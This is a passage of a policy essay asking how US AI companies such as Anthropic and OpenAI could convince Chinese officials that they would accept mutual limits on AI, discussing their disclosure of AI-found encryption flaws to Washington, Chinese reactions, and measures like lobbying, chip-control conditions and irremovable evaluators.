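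An official in Beijing could accept all of this and still be alarmed, because the US government includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the NSA's own warning of 2 December, which called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Because the companies withheld the dates, the official cannot tell how long the agency has known. If the weaknesses are exploitable, the agency might now be able to read Chinese messages that it recorded years ago.

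He also doesn't know whether China's own systems are at risk. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies did not say whether the flaws affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. China's national standard for digital signatures also uses elliptic curves. The advice to adopt post-quantum standards helps him less than it helps an American bank, because China is still choosing its own. In September, it published 119 proposals for researchers to attack. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers in Finland and China have since compiled 556 security findings about the proposals and credited Chinese AI models with helping to make 63 of them.

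American officials should find his suspicion familiar. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and Western security experts have worried that Chinese spies see the reports before anyone fixes the flaws. In November, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's model found weaknesses in three of the Chinese proposals, and the lab also followed ordinary disclosure practice by notifying the designers. Nobody was using those designs yet, so telling the designers first gave intelligence agencies little advantage.

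The official learns almost nothing from the disclosure about whether Anthropic or OpenAI would accept joint limits with China, because nearly any American company would have told Washington first, whether or not it wanted such limits. But he does learn that when these companies discover something of great military value, the US government hears about it early and helps decide what everyone else hears. Each advance in their models may therefore strengthen the American state, even if the companies don't want to help it against China.

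The first Chinese reports on the statement were neutral. On 6 December, CCTV Finance, part of the state broadcaster, relayed it without criticism, including the report to Washington. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明* (2026) covered it at greater length and added that neither company had said whether attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. It also translated the companies' remark that American labs "are not the only research labs", which a Chinese reader could easily take as a reference to China.

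News reports from the following day reveal little about what officials think, and Chinese officials were worried about these companies' models well before December. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

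Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have sent the details to Beijing themselves, but they could have publicly urged Washington to warn other governments, including China's, perhaps through the new incident channel. They mentioned neither China nor the channel in their statement. Such a request would have lost them some goodwill in Washington, and a company that cared only about American advantage would have had little reason to make it.

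### Can Washington override any company?

A sceptic in Beijing could say that none of this matters, because no company can reassure China while the US government can overrule it. The sceptic could cite the Pentagon dispute, after which Anthropic's classified work went to its competitors, and the June restrictions on exports of Anthropic's best models. Even if a company kept a promise to Beijing to pause, the US government might give the work to another company.

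The sceptic is right that the government limits how much a company's sincerity can achieve. Suppose an official believes there is a 77% chance that a company would accept mutual limits, as in the earlier example of a costly act, and a 20% chance (an invented figure) that Washington would. If an agreement needs both, and the two are independent, the chance of an agreement is about 15%. Removing all doubt about the company would raise that only to 20%. Increasing the chance that Washington would accept to 30% would raise it to about 23%, even with the doubts about the company unchanged.

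A company may therefore help most by changing what Washington is willing to offer, partly by building verification tools. Governments are reluctant to sign limits they cannot check, and Singer argues that these tools let companies show that they are doing what they claim. Anthropic's evaluators are testing some of the methods an inspectorate would need, including how to report on a secret project without revealing its secrets. Washington could not use METR to inspect Chinese laboratories, and Beijing would not accept it as the only inspector of American ones, but both could use its methods.

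Companies also have some influence over policy. Seventeen days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, a president who disliked his views signed an accord that included outside evaluators. The accord made their use voluntary, and other people had suggested similar ideas, so this is modest evidence of influence.

Amodei has pushed for more specific measures to restrain China than to reach agreements with it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei, in his November essay, asks for three bills to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, complains that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research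 as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

### What a willing company could do

A company could start by lobbying for a specific agreement with China, as Anthropic does for specific bills. This wouldn't go as far as Lifland wants, but it would distinguish the company from one that would never accept mutual limits. Lifland points to two drafts, Plan A and Plan S, and a company that disliked both could publish its own. Such lobbying would be risky for a company that opposed limits, because Congress or the White House might agree.

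Anthropic could also say under what conditions it would support easing the chip controls. For example, it might support selling China a particular class of chip once inspectors had confirmed for a year that neither country was training models above an agreed size. Amodei may have no such conditions, since he fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI even if the AI were safe. If so, he could say that he would support keeping the controls whatever China agreed to. The Chinese government would dislike that answer, but it would at least know what he was offering.

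Anthropic could make its evaluators harder to remove, with a fixed-term contract that it cannot cancel and a large penalty if it tries. It could offer to show a joint body the evidence it redacted, provided that a Chinese developer did the same. Any frontier developer could also ask Congress for a law that stops the government from forcing a company to hand over a model it has held back for safety reasons. Only Congress could pass such a law, but a company that asked for it would be using its political influence to address the risk of a forced handover, which makes its own promises hard to believe.

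A company that wants mutual limits might still have reasons to stay quiet. Publicly stating the terms it would accept could weaken American negotiators, who would rather open by asking for more, and after the Pentagon dispute the company would have to expect retaliation. Beijing should therefore not read much into a company's silence, but it should pay close attention if a company does state its terms.
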